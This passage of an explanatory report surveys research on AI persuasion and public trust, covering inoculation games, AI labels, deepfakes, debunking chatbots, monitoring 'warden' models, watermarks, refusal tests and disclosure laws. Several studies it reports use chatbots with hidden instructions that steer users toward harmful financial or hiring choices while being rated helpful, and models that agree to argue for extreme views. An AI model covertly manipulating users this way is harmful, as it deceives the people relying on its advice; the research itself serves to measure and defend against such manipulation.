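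In Poland, only the fact-checks reduced belief in false claims, while four of the six messages reduced belief in true ones. In Hong Kong, none of the messages had a clear effect. The researchers had designed three of the six messages to avoid causing general doubt, but these worked no better than the ordinary versions.

The fact-check that stressed who made the claim reduced belief in a false claim by 0.35 points and in a true one by 0.11, about a third as much. But people in the earlier example receive 19 honest messages for every deceptive one, so they would lose about 2 points of belief in true claims for every 0.35 points they lose in a false one. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on how much harm a false belief does.

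When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. A single warning is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently cynical, but the experiment can't show what happens to people who see such warnings every week.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation games also make people distrust true information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed five earlier studies and concluded that the games do. Four teams then repeated one of the original experiments on the game Bad News, adding more true posts. The game again reduced belief in false posts, but it reduced belief in true posts by the same or nearly the same amount.

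Many experiments measure discernment as the average rating of true news minus that of false news, but this gap can change just because readers become more suspicious. Suppose a reader accepts 98 percent of true headlines and 84 percent of false ones, a gap of 14 points. After a warning, the reader accepts 69 percent of the true ones and 31 percent of the false ones. The gap has grown to 38 points, but *d′* is about 1 both times, so the reader has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. If an already suspicious reader becomes more so, the gap may shrink with no loss of skill.

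Simchon and colleagues, including Sander van der Linden, replied with a more favourable re-analysis of 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes this as the proponents responding with much more evidence.

The size of the new analysis is a good reason to take it seriously, but it measures something slightly different: how well people tell credible content from manipulative content, whereas the critics asked about true and false news. A true story can use frightening language, so a player who learned to mark down such language would do well on a test of manipulation and still reject some true stories.

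The games may also work better if players find out whether they were right. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises to the games and found that discernment improved. Several inoculation researchers, including van der Linden, worked on the study. The result fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students learned nothing from an adviser's errors until they saw the correct answers.

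### Labels that lower belief in true headlines

An "AI-generated" label describes how a message was made, but readers may take it as a judgment of whether the message is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In one, they varied whether the labels were correct, missing from some AI headlines or attached to some human-written ones. The label lowered people's belief in a headline and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. According to blue News, the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

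The second experiment tested how readers interpreted the label. The Decoder reports that participants who were told AI had only improved the style and clarity were no more sceptical than usual, while those told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article were more sceptical. People who read no definition reacted like the second group, presumably because they assumed that no journalist had been involved. Readers would therefore be less likely to believe a newspaper that used AI only to tidy its sentences if its label didn't explain how AI was used.

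By contrast, Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label had no detectable effect on how much policy arguments persuaded people. A headline makes a claim without giving reasons, so readers have to rely mostly on its source, while an argument gives reasons they can weigh directly. If this explains the difference, labels would do little to weaken a persuader that offers many reasons, and would do more to reduce belief in accurate news that people have to take on trust.

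### Does distrust settle on the right sources?

People who begin by doubting everything might later learn whom to rely on, in which case their distrust would do temporary harm while they adapt to AI. If they never learn, it would harm honest sources permanently.

Deepfakes seem to leave people uncertain. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment with 2,005 British adults, based on a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele speaks as Barack Obama and then reveals the trick. Some participants saw versions without the reveal. The researchers found no evidence that these versions misled people, but 36 percent of those who watched them could not tell whether they were true, significantly more than among those who saw the full video. Participants who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, even after the researchers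 accounted for their earlier level of trust.

That last finding is a correlation, since the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel unsure. Good Authority also raises the possibility that declining trust is rational, and for social media it may be. But people can also come to doubt authentic material. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, report that realistic AI videos disrupt confidence in authentic ones. Lavan and colleagues similarly found that people who heard cloned voices were more doubtful of real recordings.

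General trust in the media has proved harder to shift. Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's false claim of misinformation did not lower trust compared with no reply. Trust was lower than among people who read an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporting was accurate. In the German experiment, trust was about the same among participants who read the false deepfake claim and those who read the apology. However, participants were exposed only once, and in most of the American experiments fewer than 30 percent of the control group trusted the media to begin with.

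The best evidence that distrust need not drive people away from news comes from a field experiment with the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, described by Campante, Durante and colleagues in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. The newspaper showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But their daily visits to the newspaper's website and app rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterward.

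After five months, the readers who had received the lesson were also 1.1 percent more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which the researchers say is a drop of about one-third in the cancellation rate. These figures imply that about 2 in 100 of these readers cancelled, and that about 3 would have without the lesson.

Campante and colleagues explain this by arguing that a reliable source can become more valuable relative to others even as people trust it less. Suppose a reader thinks 90 percent of the newspaper's images are genuine, and 80 percent of those on social media. After the lesson, the estimates fall to 87 and 60 percent. The reader trusts the newspaper less, but its advantage has grown from 10 points to 27. A survey that measured only trust would show the decline but not the reader's move towards the better source.

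The participants already read a respected newspaper, and the lesson may have reminded some of them to visit it. The increase in visits also doesn't prove that they believed what they read there. People without a source they trust might conclude only that everything is probably fake.

Some researchers think readers who distrust everything are a bigger problem than gullible ones. The 40-country analysis by Pfänder and Altay supports this view, since participants already leaned towards disbelief. The base-rate example does too. The wary person still believes 20 of the 50 deceptive messages. Perfect detection would remove those 20 errors, but raising the share of honest messages the person believes from 60 to just over 62 percent would remove as many.

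That calculation treats all errors as equal, but believing a cloned voice can harm a person far more than ignoring an accurate story. The view that too little trust does more harm is strongest for news, where people rarely meet false stories and one error seldom ruins anybody. It is weaker for a private conversation in which an AI persuader makes dozens of claims, many of them wrong. A sensible person might therefore trust newspapers more and campaign chatbots less, but this requires judging each source separately.

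People can make such judgements when they see a source's record, as the students who received feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A reader can sometimes check a newspaper's record, because it publishes corrections and its rivals point out its mistakes. Most of a chatbot's answers are private, so nobody can check them this way.

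## What software, platforms and law can do on the public's behalf

Journalists and rival campaigns can't check what a chatbot tells one person in private, but a second program on that person's phone could. Some researchers hope that such software, backed by platforms and laws, will mean most people don't have to learn to resist AI persuaders.

Speed is the best argument for this view. A company can update a warning assistant for all its users overnight, just as a developer can replace a persuader. If both run on the same kind of language model, the assistant should improve about as fast as the persuader. The warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* worked on people who had read it minutes earlier, and a phone could display it before every chat so people wouldn't have to remember it. In the race model, the lag would shrink from years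 to weeks, and people who never think about persuasion would be as safe as those who do.

### AI that corrects false beliefs

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Participants explained why they found the theory convincing. The model summarized their belief in a statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief fell sharply, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Earlier corrections usually had modest effects, which often vanished among committed believers.

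Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the cause by changing one feature at a time. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 believers, they told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and others that they were entering a debate. Other participants talked to a model that wrote about half as much, or one instructed to inform rather than persuade. None of these changes weakened the effect much, but telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning did. In the second experiment, with 903 people, the effect survived when a single tailored message replaced the conversation.

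Defenders can therefore be open about their aim, at least when the evidence supports them. By contrast, the political chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested lost about half its influence when people could read its instructions. The two studies differ in their subjects and in what they disclosed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

GPT-4o has talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Outside a paid survey, a devoted believer also has little reason to start a conversation with a debunking chatbot.

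Tools that help people judge what they read may leave them less able to do so alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a small 2025 study, followed 67 people who judged news items with an AI's help. They did better while the AI was helping, but by the fourth week they did worse than before on new items without it.

### An assistant that warns its user

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested warnings shown during a conversation. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as that they should take more financial risk. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and they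 could click to see the phrase and an explanation.

People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful conclusion on a 100-point scale, while those with the warnings moved 3.3. Even so, about 40 percent of the warned group's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives.

The interface displayed the persuader's own record of which tactic it planned to use at each turn, so the result shows what a perfect detector could do. A real persuader would not supply that record. When two of Smith and colleagues labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it could not show whether the warnings made people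 suspicious of advice in general.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately advises the user, without seeing the persuader's plans. In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. Half of the advisers had a hidden goal, usually to get the participant to choose a worse option. These advisers succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one.

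A warden may have an easier job than a program that has to name the exact tactic, because it only has to detect that an adviser is pushing one option. Most of these decisions also had a better and a worse answer, such as a better candidate or a cheaper fund, which helps. A warden has no such answer to point to when a chatbot argues about immigration.

With a warden present, honest advisers also succeeded less often, by 8.6 percentage points. If every decision matters equally, the benefits outweigh the costs only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative:

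35.0 × *m* = 8.6 × (1 − *m*), which gives *m* = 0.20

Here *m* is the share of conversations that are manipulative. Few people face a share that high today. But some of the false alarms did little harm. For instance, when a coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people who had a warden often offered to send the specific files instead. Wardens would make the most sense where manipulation is common or costly, such as in calls and chats that ask for money.

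### Can an old warden stop a new persuader?

The most useful result in *LLM Wardens* on the race between persuaders and defences comes from simulations in which language models also played the people making decisions. Wachowiak and colleagues used seven families of models, with the strongest model in each family as the persuader. The persuader achieved its hidden goal in 34.7 percent of conversations without a warden, 10.8 percent with a warden as strong as itself, and 13.5 percent with the weakest model in the family as warden.

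In one family, the weak warden was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and the persuader was GPT-5.4, from 2026. This is like the carry-over test proposed earlier for people, but with software as the defender. Most of the protection remained despite the two-year gap, so a defender might stay useful even when it is a year or two older than the persuader.

Simulated people are poor stand-ins for real ones, and Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well. The simulated wardens also hurt honest advisers more, setting them back 14.8 points. In the test with real people, the warden was only slightly older than the persuader, so nobody yet knows how well an outdated warden would protect people.

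### Who controls the assistant

Whoever supplies the defending assistant can also use it to persuade people. Users would consult it when they were unsure whom to believe, and participants in the warden experiment rated their assistant 3.9 out of 5 for trust on average. If honest warnings can change a third of decisions, dishonest ones could presumably change many too.

Users might not notice an adviser's hidden objective. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with such an objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated them as helpful. If one person in five would have chosen badly without the adviser, between 56 and 67 percent would do so with it.

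A warden's bias could be much subtler than that, and unintentional. Wachowiak and colleagues worry that a warden might be more suspicious of some values or groups than others. If it flagged arguments for lower taxes slightly more often than arguments for higher ones, users couldn't see the pattern, because each sees only the warnings in their own chats. Researchers could find it by giving the warden pairs of conversations that differ only in which side the chatbot takes, if the supplier lets them.

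If a small model is enough, as the finding on weak wardens suggests, people could run a warden on their own devices and keep their conversations private. They could also get it from a supplier with no stake in the persuader. But most people use whatever comes with their phone or chatbot, and a warden most needs to be independent of the company that makes the chatbot.

### Marks, identity checks and refusals

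Software can try to identify text written by AI. A developer can put a hidden statistical mark, or watermark, in everything its model writes. In one method, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before each word and nudges the model towards one half. Unmarked text uses the favoured half about 50 percent of the time. If marked text used it 70 percent of the time, a 200-word article would contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word text message would contain about 14 instead of 10, but about one unmarked message in 17 would contain at least that many by chance.

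Campaign texts are short by design. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos supplies texting agents, said in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) that his firm advises that bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the mark out.

Platforms can require users to prove their identity. This should work best against an operator who runs thousands of accounts under invented names, since each account would need its own real person. It would do little about an AI agent that a campaign runs openly for its candidate, or about a chatbot that people open themselves. It would also hurt people with good reasons to post anonymously.

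Developers can also stop their models from arguing for certain things. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests this by instructing models to persuade users of views that range from the harmless (cake is better than pie) to support for terrorism. In August 2025, even the most cautious model it tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade in such cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35 percent for its predecessor.

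Developers can thus add a limit within six months and lose one just as fast. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also varied with its settings, from about 90 percent with brief reasoning to 25 percent with long reasoning. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently given how much Gemini's behavior changed between versions.

Refusals do little to limit AI persuasion on ordinary political issues. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still agreed to argue for conspiracy theories in at least 80 percent of cases. A model that refused to argue about immigration or taxes couldn't help speechwriters and students with those topics, and a campaign could switch to an open model that doesn't refuse.

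### How long the law takes

Laws leave dated records, so their lag is easier to measure than the public's. The table shows the time from the appearance of a practice to the day a rule on it began to apply.

| Practice | Appeared | Rule | Applies from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that can pass for people | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Maine: businesses must disclose them to consumers | September 2025 | 2 years 10 months |
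| The same | November 2022 | European Union: AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| The same | November 2022 | Washington State: chatbot law | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fake Biden call | January 2024 | New Hampshire: Deepfake Act | January 2025 | about 1 year |
| AI agents that text voters | 2025 (launch of Convos) | California and North Dakota: disclosure in the first message | by July 2026 | at most 18 months |

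The American dates come from Mondaq's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency To Risk Management*, Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026), WashU Law's *Political Media* and Javaid. The starting points are debatable because simpler chatbots existed long before ChatGPT, and other firms may have sold texting agents before Convos did.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text about matters of public interest. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, less than two months after the European Commission published a voluntary guide to meeting them, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reports a grace period until 2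 December 2026 for generative systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that 31 US states had laws on election deepfakes by June 2026. California and Texas passed theirs in 2019, before most people had seen a deepfake, but most states waited until 2024 or later. When Vermont's legislature approved a disclosure bill in February 2026, one of its members told Vermont Public, "This horse shot out of the barn a long time ago". Rules on text conversations with AI are rarer.

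The law moves fastest when an old rule already covers the new practice. By May 2024, four months after the Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission had confirmed that existing law banned cloned voices in automated calls, although lawmakers had written it without these tools in mind, according to Fortune (2024). Disclosure rules should also carry over to new tools, because they apply to a practice rather than a particular model.

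Rules can fail after they take effect. A federal court struck down Hawaii's 2024 law on deceptive election media as unconstitutional (State and Federal Communications, 2026). Enforcement can also lag behind elections. *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes unlabelled videos by an Oregon candidate for Congress, which state officials were still investigating in July, after the candidate had lost the May primary. The wording of a disclosure matters too. In one demonstration that CBS News tried, a bot's first message introduced it as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which some voters might take to mean a person.

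Most of these laws require campaigns or companies to disclose that a machine is involved. In the experiments described earlier, this disclosure was far less effective than revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions, which lawmakers could require instead. Campaigns already give their vendors instructions and approved documents, which they could publish.
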